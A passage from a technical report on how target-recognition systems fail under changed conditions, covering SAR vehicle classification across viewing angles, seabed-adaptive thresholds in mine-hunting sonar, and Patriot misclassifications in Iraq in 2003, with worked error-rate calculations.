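Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained at one angle averaged 57.9% and those trained at three averaged 56.3%. For vehicles viewed at 45 degrees, training only at 30 degrees worked better than dividing the images between 15 and 30, because the images from 15 degrees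 replaced more useful ones. The result might be different with far more data at every angle.

The same 15-degree gap between training and test angles could also have very different effects. A network trained at 30 degrees was 71.0% accurate at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees was only 41.6% accurate at 60. That was lower than the 47.4% accuracy of a network trained at 45 degrees and tested at 15, a gap of 30 degrees.

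None of these networks could abstain, so none of the figures is an abstention rate. They do limit what any threshold could achieve. Let a be the accuracy without abstention and e the limit on the selective error. By the earlier formula for the ideal system, the lowest possible abstention rate, unless a already exceeds 1 − e, is

1 − a / (1 − e)

The table applies this formula to Shaya's results with an error limit of 5%.

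| Test | Accuracy without abstention | Lowest possible abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 96.8% | 0% |
| New scenes, whole image | 22.8% | 76% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 30.8% | 68% |
| Angle gap of 15 degrees | 57% | 40% |
| Angle gap of 30 degrees | 39% | 59% |
| Angle gap of 45 degrees | 26% | 73% |

A real system would have to abstain more often. By the same formula, if a system with 22.8% accuracy in a new scene kept the 16% abstention rate of the earlier worked example, at least 73% of its declarations would be wrong, so a steady abstention rate under a change this large would be a sign of failure.

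### Vehicles missing from part of the library

An armed force's reference library, the set of labeled images from which the system learns, usually covers most vehicles at most angles and has gaps for a few. It seldom lacks an entire viewing angle. Gaps are hard to avoid because SAR flights are expensive, which limits the number of targets and operating conditions that anyone can record (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025, *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*).

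Shaya simulated such a library with two angles, A and B. Thirty vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle, and the other ten had 230 at A and none at B. Shaya then tested the network at B, and repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten missing from B. The results for the missing types can be compared with those of a network trained without images of any vehicle at B.

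| A and B | Accuracy if no vehicle has images at B | Accuracy on missing vehicles if the others have images at B | Missing vehicles labeled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 degrees | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15 and 45 degrees | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15 and 60 degrees | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding training images of other vehicles at the test angle made the network worse at recognizing the vehicles it had not seen at that angle. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the thirty vehicles it has seen at 60 degrees. The angle would then bias the network toward those thirty classes and away from the correct one when it is shown a vehicle it has not seen at 60 degrees.

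Shaya compares the 89.5% with the 75% expected from guessing evenly among all 40 types. The effect looks stronger among the wrong answers alone. At the 45-degree gap, 91% of the answers for missing vehicles were wrong, and about 98% of those wrong answers named one of the thirty well-covered types. Guessing evenly among the wrong types would put that figure at 77%.

The network correctly named the thirty covered vehicles more than 80% of the time at 45 degrees and 68.6% at 60 degrees. If a test happened to include only those vehicles, the system would appear to work tolerably well at 60 degrees.

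### Whether low scores expose the gap

Shaya concludes that when a vehicle is missing from the library, the network confidently identifies it as another vehicle rather than reporting low confidence or answering "unknown". The experiment shows that the network misidentifies missing vehicles, but not that it does so confidently, because it had to choose one of 40 names for every image and the study reports no scores. Of 1,000 images of missing vehicles, 895 would receive the name of a covered vehicle whether the typical score was 0.95 or 0.30, but only a score of 0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.8.

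Shaya's code is public, so a researcher could settle this by setting a threshold on images of the covered vehicles, keeping it fixed, and counting how many images of the missing vehicles fall below it. Existing radar studies provide indirect evidence, mostly about vehicles that are absent from the library altogether.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and examined its highest softmax score on test images of all ten. A threshold on this score separated familiar from unfamiliar vehicles fairly well. When they trained on the other five vehicles instead, the scores overlapped heavily, although the best threshold hardly changed. They chose the threshold using the test images, including those of unfamiliar vehicles. Whether the scores reveal an unfamiliar vehicle therefore depends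 on which vehicles the network was trained on, so a good result on the range with one stand-in for an unknown enemy vehicle is little evidence of how well the network will detect another.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, come closest to the measurement that Shaya's study lacks. They trained a system on images of only six of the ten MSTAR vehicles, taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees. It had to name those six and reject the other four. They tested it under the standard condition, at 15 degrees, and again after a larger change in depression angle. With 100 training images per vehicle, it accepted 97.9% of the known vehicles in the standard test and 97.0% after the larger change, but the share of unknown vehicles it accepted rose from 0.39% to 7.99%.

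Suppose that one vehicle in ten is unknown, as in theater B of the worked example. Out of 10,000 images, the system would accept 8,812 in the standard test, including 4 of unknown vehicles. After the change of angle, it would accept 8,814, including 80 of unknown vehicles. The abstention rate would be 11.9% in both cases, but the system would declare twenty times as many unknown vehicles as known after the change.

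The 80 false acceptances may be the smaller part of the problem. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.1%. If these figures apply to the known vehicles that the system accepted, total wrong declarations would rise from about 140 to more than 1,000. The drop in accuracy is less certain than the rise in false acceptances, because false acceptances rose at all five training set sizes, whereas accuracy was slightly higher after the change with 60 images per vehicle.

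These results make Shaya's inference plausible, since a network kept accepting known vehicles at an unfamiliar angle almost as readily as before. They do not prove it, because rejection in the study by Wang and colleagues comes from a specially trained part of the network rather than a softmax threshold, and every vehicle in the study had the same coverage of angles.

Researchers seldom measure a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar data under the same change in conditions. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes a network trained at 17 degrees and tested at 30, but it tests the detection of unfamiliar objects under the standard condition. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compares accuracy and detection on simulated and measured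 SAR images. It finds that a detector of unfamiliar data cannot substitute for measuring the classifier's accuracy.

### Deferring on a known angle gap

Shaya proposes a rule based on the depression angle instead of the score. The aircraft's navigation data give this angle for every image, and the library's records list the angles at which it holds each vehicle. For each vehicle the target might be, the system calculates the difference between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the library. If the difference is too large, it passes the image to an analyst. Because the calculation doesn't use the network's output, the network's overconfidence can't affect the result.

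The rule would also make part of the abstention rate predictable. If a planned flight will take 30% of its images at 60 degrees and the library ends at 45, a limit of 10 degrees will send at least 30% of the images to analysts. The unit can calculate this before takeoff and assign enough analysts.

Shaya has not tested the rule, and its value depends on which vehicles the system checks. If the system checks only the vehicle that the network has named, the rule would miss most of the errors on missing vehicles. In the experiment at 15 and 60 degrees, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as vehicles that the library held at 60 degrees, for which the gap is zero. If the system instead checks all 40 types and defers when any of them has a large gap, it would catch these errors but would also send all other images at 60 degrees to an analyst, including those of the thirty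 vehicles it knows. A practical version would need a list of the vehicles likely to be in the theater, so it would depend on intelligence about the enemy's equipment.

The limit on the gap is also hard to set. At 15 degrees, the smallest gap tested, accuracy already ranged from 37% to 73% depending on the angles involved, so a single limit would be too strict in the middle of the range or too loose at the steep end. The limit would also have to depend on the task. Methods that had to distinguish only three MSTAR vehicles averaged 98% accuracy after a 13-degree change, from 17 to 30 degrees.

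Other differences are harder to express as a gap. Azimuth depends on which way the vehicle is facing, so the system has to estimate it from the image, and Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates can be wrong. Terrain has no natural scale. A planner could list the kinds of ground the library covers and have the system defer everywhere else, but nobody has shown how finely the list would need to distinguish them.

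### The Air Force test described in 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a case in which a recognition system's confidence stayed high when the viewing angle changed. The account comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

An experimental target recognition program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%, and he blamed the training data.

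Very little else is public. Defense One does not name the program, say whether the sensors were radars or cameras, or give the number of images. It doesn't explain whether the 25% refers to finding the missiles or identifying them. It is also unclear whether the 90% was an average score, a typical score or a forecast of the system's overall accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the 25% result occurred "in real conditions", but the original article describes only a test.

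Simpson did not mention a threshold or an abstention rate either. If the 90% was the typical score on each image, any threshold well below 0.9 would have accepted most of the answers, and about three-quarters of them would have been wrong. If it was an average of widely varying scores, a threshold might have removed some of the errors. But even if a system that is right 25% of the time scored every correct answer above every wrong one, it would have to abstain on at least 74% of its images to keep its selective error at or below 5%.

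The test supports Shaya's suspicion about confidence more directly than Shaya's own experiments do, but in far less detail. It also shows the advantage of a rule based on viewing angle. The testers knew that the second sensor looked almost straight down and that the training images were not taken from that angle, so they could have sent every image to an analyst without checking any scores.

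## Mine-hunting sonar and thresholds set by seabed type

A sea mine shows up clearly on sonar against smooth sand but may be hard to distinguish among ripples or rocks. Some mine-hunting systems therefore measure the seabed during a survey and adjust the threshold or the vehicle's route to suit it. This approach resembles Shaya's rule for viewing angles, but engineers have built these systems and tried some of them at sea.

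### How sonar shows a mine

An autonomous underwater vehicle travels in straight lines above the seabed, sends pulses of sound to both sides and records the echoes. An object on the bottom reflects sound strongly and appears as a bright patch, called a highlight. It also blocks sound from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow. If the vehicle is at altitude a above a flat bottom, and a shadow of length s ends at horizontal distance d from the vehicle, the object's height is a × s / d. For example, a 2.5-meter shadow that ends 50 meters from a vehicle at an altitude of 10 meters belongs to an object half a meter tall.

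In ordinary sidescan sonar, the detail along the vehicle's track depends on range and frequency. Synthetic aperture sonar combines many pulses, much as synthetic aperture radar does, and keeps the same resolution at every range. *Exploiting performance measures from advanced SAS systems for autonomous MCM operations* (Sæbø, 2019) shows a shipwreck imaged at a resolution of 4 by 4 centimeters. The method works only if the vehicle can measure its own position very precisely.

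Recognition software searches these images for mine-like patterns, scores each one, and reports those above a threshold as "contacts". The detection rate is the share of mines it reports, and a false alarm is a contact that is not a mine. Like the road-scene detectors described earlier, the software discards anything below the threshold, so raising the threshold misses more mines and lowering it gives operators more contacts to check. Systems that do abstain usually do so for a whole patch of seabed.

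### Ripples, rock and clutter

Sand ripples produce rows of highlights and shadows, some of them about the size of a mine. Rocks produce single highlights with shadows, as mines do. Both cause more false alarms. The seabed can also hide real mines, which may lie in the shadow of a tall rock or sink into soft mud.

Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack (2007), in *Combining Model-Based and In Situ Performance Prediction*, attribute part of the effect to background brightness. An object stands out on smooth sand because few background pixels are as bright as a highlight or as dark as a shadow. Rippled sand has a much wider range of brightness, which overlaps with both highlights and shadows. Strong echoes from the bottom or the surface can also brighten shadows until they disappear.

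The density of clutter affects the share of contacts that are false, even if the software handles each object equally well everywhere. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, tested networks on 67,083 small sonar images, of which 431 contained targets. With the threshold set to find 85% of the targets, one of their better networks gave 643 false alarms, or about 1% of the images without a target. It would also find about 366 real targets, so 64% of its contacts would be false. In another recent test collection, clutter outnumbers targets by only about four to one, so with the same detection and false alarm rates, fewer than 5% of the contacts would be false.

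### A table of thresholds

At the OCEANS conference in 2010, researchers from the US Navy's laboratory in Panama City, Florida, and Florida Atlantic University presented a four-step method that chooses its threshold according to the seabed (Gazagnaire, Cobb and Beaujean, *Environmentally-adaptive automated target recognition algorithm using parametric characterization of seabed textures*).

1. Generate a large set of sonar images with targets at various ranges and orientations on various kinds of seabed.
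2. Train the system on each kind of seabed separately, and store the best threshold for each in a look-up table.
3. During a survey, estimate the texture of the seabed from the statistics of the new image.
4. Use the estimate to find the matching entry in the table, and apply that threshold to the image.

On varied seabeds, this system performed better than one with fixed thresholds trained on images from a wide range of environments. However, the training images were synthetic, and the table covered only the seabed types the engineers had chosen.

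*Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations* (Daniell, 2015) shows on real images why one threshold for all seabeds is a poor compromise. Daniell used synthetic aperture images of three areas, two mostly flat and one with ripples, rocks and many mine-like objects. The images contained about 400 views of dummy mines, including repeat views of the same object. The recognition software gave scores between roughly −3 and 3. Most mines on flat seabed scored above zero and most false alarms scored below it, but mines on textured seabed had lower scores. A threshold strict enough to remove the false alarms from ripples also removed mines there, and on flat seabed it discarded low-scoring mines for no benefit. Daniell estimated that the threshold on flat seabed could drop to −1 with little effect on the total number of false alarms.

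Daniell trained a small neural network, rather than building a table, to turn the original score and four measurements into a new score. The measurements were the spacing of the texture, how strongly the texture runs in one direction, the density of mine-like objects, and the height of the contact. A table with one row for each of three seabed types is easy to build, but dividing each of the four measurements into ten steps would make 10,000 entries, far more than 400 targets could fill.

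Half of the contacts served for training and half for testing. At detection rates between 85% and 92%, the new score reduced false alarms by more than 70%. The reduction was over 90% among ripples, but in complex areas such as rocks the number of false alarms changed by no more than 5%. A version that used only seabed type, close to a three-row table, removed fewer false alarms than the full version. Daniell attributes most of the gain to adjustments within each type and less to differences between types, so a coarse table probably misses much of the possible benefit.

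The training and test contacts came from the same three areas, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work in another sea. Daniell also found that nobody had placed dummy mines in the rocky parts, so the network could reduce its training error by rejecting everything on rocky ground. In a theater with mines among rocks, such a system would report few false alarms and might find no mines. Daniell's remedy is to insert simulated mines evenly across the training images and give more weight to rare kinds of seabed.

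### Estimating performance from the sonar data

Other systems leave the recognition threshold unchanged and estimate how well mine hunting is working in each part of the survey. Engineers call this "through-the-sensor" estimation because it uses the images the sonar has just taken. It doesn't require knowing where the mines are.

The 2007 method by Gazagnaire and colleagues moves a window of about 1.7 by 1.7 meters across the image and calculates an effective signal-to-noise ratio for each position. The ratio starts from the brightest pixel divided by the average, rises with the number of pixels a mine would cover, and falls when the background has many very bright and very dark pixels. The result selects a stored curve that gives the probability of classifying a mine correctly at each false alarm rate. Roughness and weak shadows reduce a separate estimate of the probability that the sonar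 detects the mine at all. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(detected and classified) = P(detected) × P(classified correctly | detected)

Sonar images cannot show how many mines are buried, so the user must supply that number. The researchers learned the stored curves from synthetic data and checked the tool only informally on several Navy sonars. The US Navy's Expeditionary Warfare Division nevertheless chose the tool as its trusted model for defining what its systems could do.

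The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) built a similar model, MCM Insite, which uses two measurements. Image quality measures how clearly the sonar would show a mine at a given spot, and image complexity measures how hard the mine would be to distinguish from the seabed there. The model looks up each pair of values in a table learned from a large sonar database with known true results, and produces a map of expected performance. Sæbø notes that the table is specific to the sonar system and the type of mine, so a new type of enemy mine requires a new table even if the seabed is familiar.

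The quality measurement covers changes in the water as well as the seabed. In *Through-the-sensor sharpness estimation for synthetic aperture sonar images*, Geilhufe, Hansen and colleagues list currents that push the vehicle sideways, echoes from the surface in shallow water, and errors in the assumed speed of sound as causes of poor image quality. The speed of sound varies by up to 4%, or about 60 meters per second, with depth and season. When they reprocessed a good image from the Oslofjord with an error of only 10 meters per second, the image blurred and distant objects shifted by about a meter. A system using a threshold table indexed by texture alone could mistake a blurred image of ripples for smoother ground and apply the wrong threshold.

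Geilhufe and colleagues measure blur by comparing the width of small bright points with the narrowest the sonar could produce. A featureless seabed has no such points, so the model has to rely on data about the vehicle's motion there.

Past surveys offer another way to estimate performance. Software first sorts the textures from many surveys into groups and records what share of each survey falls into each group. It then compares the shares p in a new survey with the shares q in an old one, using the chi-squared distance. A common form is

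distance = Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

Suppose a new survey is 60% ripples and 40% flat sand. Its distance is 0.02 from an old survey with equal shares of each, and 0.55 from one with 10% ripples and 90% flat sand. The estimated detection rate for the new survey is the rate the software achieved in the closest old surveys. This is usually a better guide than an average over all past surveys. Like any comparison based on proportions, it can mislead, because two seabeds with the same mix of textures may hold different mines.

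### Lessons from operational use

Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, present lessons from using recognition software in mine countermeasures. They work at SeeByte, the Edinburgh company with which Daniell also did the earlier research. The main problem they address is that performance drops quickly outside easy seabeds. Strong textures and acoustic artifacts lead the software to report false contacts or miss real objects, and drifting sediment and marine growth change how the objects look.

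Their first remedy is to test the recognition software on the seabed the vehicle is surveying. A program estimates the shape of the bottom from the sonar image, places a three-dimensional model of a mine on it, and calculates the echo and shadow the mine would produce. A neural network then makes the result look like an image from the real sonar. The recognition software searches this image, and the program records whether it found the mine. Repeating this with mines in many random places gives a map of detection rates. Processing each sonar image takes between half a second and a minute, which is fast enough to run aboard the vehicle.

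In the example shown, the software missed more of the simulated mines in marine growth than on flat seabed. It also did worse at long range, where shadows cover more of the image.

A second method lets operators name the kinds of seabed. A network encodes thousands of patches, each 3 meters square, and a clustering program groups the similar ones. An operator looks at typical patches from each group and labels the group, for example as flat sand, ripples or marine growth, or just as easy or complex. On six simulated surveys with different seabeds, the program sorted patches with 85% precision, and most mistakes came from artifacts. Sonar experts compared its maps with real images and found that they matched.

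SeeByte connected the map of detection rates to Neptune, its software for controlling underwater vehicles. An operator sets a minimum detection rate, and at the end of the mission the vehicle returns to any area below it. Surveys with several passes showed that the same ground could look easy from one direction and complex from another. Guerneve and colleagues conclude that a full description of the seabed needs either two passes at right angles or a separate seabed map from which software can predict the effect of direction. They suggest recording complexity for each heading.

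The study's main measurements come from simulated missions. It doesn't report how many more real mines a vehicle found after returning to difficult areas, or how much time the extra passes took.

### A seabed missing from the table

A look-up table has no built-in response to a seabed that none of its rows describe, so a program that picks the nearest row will return a threshold however poor the match. The clustering methods have the same weakness because they assign every patch to one of their groups, just as a softmax classifier does with unfamiliar vehicles. To abstain in these cases, the system also needs a limit on how far a seabed can be from the nearest row.

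According to O'Donnell, Pate and Cook (2022), in *Imaging sonar performance estimation*, most sonar recognition algorithms had no way to assess their own performance, flag invalid data or indicate when people should not trust their results. They recommend adding a separate program to estimate performance.

When such a program finds a difficult area, the vehicle can search it again. In FFI's system, if expected performance is below a set limit after a survey, the vehicle runs a new set of lines at right angles to the first. FFI has also combined image processing, recognition and replanning in a single mission at sea, and the vehicle brought back photographs of the suspected mines. Searching from a second direction should help most with ripples, which look different along and across their length. It will help less with scattered rocks, and not at all with a buried mine that the sonar cannot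 detect from any direction.

Another option is to have an operator review the difficult areas. Daniell proposed automatic processing at a detection rate close to 100% on flat seabed, where the software had matched a human operator. On difficult seabed, the software would run at about 80% and mark those areas for review. The abstention rate is then the share of the surveyed area that needs review, which planners can estimate from a seabed chart before the mission.

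SeeByte's simulated mines don't depend on a table of seabeds, so operators can use them to find out that an unfamiliar bottom is difficult. The method requires a realistic model of the mine, however. If the enemy has laid a type for which the operators have no model, the map shows how well the software would find a different type of mine.

### New seas in 2026

Recent tests separate training and test data by location, which is closer to a move between theaters. Zimmerman and colleagues divided 148 missions this way. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained networks on two locations and tested them on a third. Average precision, which summarizes the share of contacts that are real targets across all thresholds, was 55% for a very small network from earlier sonar research and 85% for Swin-Base, a much larger one. Better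 networks can therefore reduce the loss in a new place, although Moore and colleagues chose the training settings partly by how well they worked on the test locations.

Neither study applied a threshold chosen at the old locations to the new ones. Zimmerman and colleagues chose the threshold that gave 85% detection on the test images, and Moore and colleagues reported the best balance of detections and false alarms possible at any threshold. Both methods require labels from the new location.

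The US Navy is trying to shorten the time it takes to retrain the whole model. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026 to expand its work on Project AMMO. The software monitors how detection models perform in the field and sends out corrected versions. Domino says that updating a model for new mines used to take up to six months and now takes days. Its chief operating officer said, as an example, that the Navy could prepare vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week. These figures cover the speed of an update, not the detection rate after it.

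A Navy official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* expects to need a "fleet of models" and a register to track them. The register could work as a look-up table of whole networks instead of thresholds, but it would still need a rule for seas that no entry covers.

Human review of every contact reduces dependence on a threshold. Bedrock Ocean Exploration, a commercial survey company, announced in November 2026 that its vehicles now run recognition software on board. According to the company's press release, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), contacts usually reach experts on shore within five minutes of the end of a survey line. The experts accept, reject or annotate each one while the vehicle is still on site. Their review catches false alarms but not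 mines that the software missed.

### Approving a table instead of one number

An authority that approves a single threshold needs to know how the system performs with it. To approve a table of thresholds by seabed type, the authority also needs evidence that the software chooses the right row, because a threshold that is safe on one seabed may be a bad choice on another. In the invented example below, the table has one threshold for flat sand and a stricter one for ripples.

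| Actual seabed | With the flat-sand threshold | With the ripple threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | 98% of mines found, 10 false alarms per km² | 85% found, 2 false alarms per km² |
| Ripples | 95% found, 400 false alarms per km² | 80% found, 40 false alarms per km² |

If the software always identifies the seabed correctly, it finds 98% of the mines on flat sand and gives 40 false alarms per square kilometer on ripples. If it chooses the wrong row for 15% of each seabed, detection on flat sand falls to 0.85 × 98 + 0.15 × 85 = 96%, and false alarms on ripples rise to 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 400 = 94 per square kilometer, more than double. Testing each row only on its own seabed would miss both changes, so testers have to run the whole procedure, including the texture measurement, on seabeds that the software may confuse.

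The measurement must also work with the sonar in use. Daniell found that the same two thresholds, one on texture spacing and one on direction, separated flat, rippled and complex seabed for every sonar in the study. A third measurement, based on the strength of the texture, varied between sonars. Using that measurement with a new sonar could lead to the wrong rows of the table, even over a seabed the table covers.

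Each row also needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a system finds at least 95% of mines, testers need 59 independent mines without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A table with ten seabed types needs 590 mines, or 1,180 if each type has separate entries for two headings. Simulated mines could supply these numbers cheaply, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation matches real mines on that seabed.

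## Patriot in Iraq in 2003 and classification criteria not set for the theater

When the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system used the same criteria in every theater to classify one type of missile, whereas some mine-hunting systems adjust their thresholds to the seabed. Within two weeks, Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of a third aircraft had fired on a Patriot battery.

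Much of the public evidence comes from two inquiries. A Royal Air Force board investigated the first loss, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes its findings. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war, but only a summary of its report is public.

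### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and software classifies the object into a category such as aircraft, tactical ballistic missile, or anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals.

The software compares the track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria for each threat. One characteristic is the lack of a reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a transponder on the aircraft should answer with a code.

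Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that the mode did not suit lower altitudes, where many more objects are ambiguous.

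Patriot used hand-written rules rather than comparing a learned confidence score with a threshold, so it had no abstention rate like that of a selective classifier. Broad criteria still have much the same effect as a low threshold, because more tracks meet them and are classified as missiles. But rules are easier to check in advance, because an engineer can calculate whether a planned landing approach would meet the criteria for a missile, whereas a neural network has to be tested to find out how it would label the same approach.

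### The loss of the Tornado

Early on March 23, local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The aircraft did not answer the IFF signal. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

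According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft started to descend. The board concluded that the criteria "should have been much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Criteria that cover every type of missile must allow for the fastest and slowest missiles and for both steep and shallow dives. Each added type can bring more friendly flights within the criteria. If the enemy does not have that type, the extra breadth causes false alarms without protecting anyone. Narrower criteria depend on good intelligence, though, because a battery could fail to recognize a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

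The board listed several other contributory factors:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.
- The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because it had not loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
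- The crew's training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.
- The planners of the return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

The broad criteria alone were therefore not enough to cause the loss. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. But a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria. If so, their safety depended heavily on IFF. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

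The board of inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Either way, the crew had far less time than an analyst who receives a doubtful radar image.

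### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover and that the system identified the F-16 as an enemy.

On April 2, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the track as a tactical ballistic missile, so the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles do not explain the error. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

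Hawley gives the fullest public account of what followed. After the loss of the Tornado, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

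The standby procedure was meant to let people check again before the system fired, but the command that ended standby also removed the last barrier to firing. A system that defers to an operator needs separate commands for "get ready" and "fire".

The cause is less certain than for the Tornado. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. The Defense Science Board warned that the data on the incidents were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

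### What the tests had found

Hawley found that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested that assumption. Ding cites evidence that testers had identified the specific risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

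The tests could not show how often such errors would lead to a shootdown during a large air campaign. The Pentagon's operational test office explains in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that the initial operational test of the newest version had only one flight simulator, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. Such a test was unlikely to produce ghost tracks, which came from several radars working near one another. After the war, the office called for testing during joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

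Researchers disagree about the extent to which better development could have prevented the losses. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", a term for failures that complex systems make inevitable. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit this description, but argues that most of the identification problems were known and that developers could have dealt with them earlier. With more feedback from operators during development, the designers might have seen the need for algorithms that units could adapt to the missile threats in a particular theater.

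### How a rare error becomes likely in a campaign

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot fire units were deployed. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. During the same 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew, so every aircraft that Patriot tracked was friendly or at least not Iraqi.

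In this illustration, an observation is one battery following one friendly flight. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations. The illustration assumes 2 million, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown. This rate is chosen to match the two losses, so the calculation cannot confirm it. The sizes of the test and the exercise in the table are invented.

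For n observations with an error rate p, the expected number of shootdowns is n × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Setting | Observations of friendly aircraft | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test, one battery | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Large exercise, ten batteries and 2,000 flights | 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Campaign | 2,000,000 | 2 | 86% |

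The system is equally reliable in all three rows. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shootdown, testers would need about 3 million observations, more than the assumed total for the war.

Even if the small test produced no shootdowns in 500 observations, testers could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, 2 million observations would produce about 12,000 shootdowns.

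The share of engagements that are wrong, which corresponds to the selective error, also depends on the mix of targets, as it did with clutter in sonar images. Suppose a test includes nine missiles and 500 friendly observations, and the system engages all nine. The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.0005, or about 0.006% of the total. In the campaign it is 2 out of 11, or 18%, which is the share that Hawley reports for US units. Neither the chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft nor the chance of engaging a missile has changed. This is a mix shift, as in theater A of the worked example, but much more extreme. (Ding's figure of 25% comes from counting the F-16 incident as well, for three out of 12.)

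Testers can learn more by counting errors that occur before a shootdown. Suppose one friendly observation in 1,000 matches a missile's flight profile, IFF fails in one of 50 such cases, and the crew fires in one of 20 of those. Multiplying these invented figures gives the same rate of one in a million. The large exercise would probably produce no shootdown, but it would produce about 20 profile matches, enough to show that the criteria were too broad. If criteria written for the theater cut the matches by 90%, they would also cut shootdowns of this kind by 90%.

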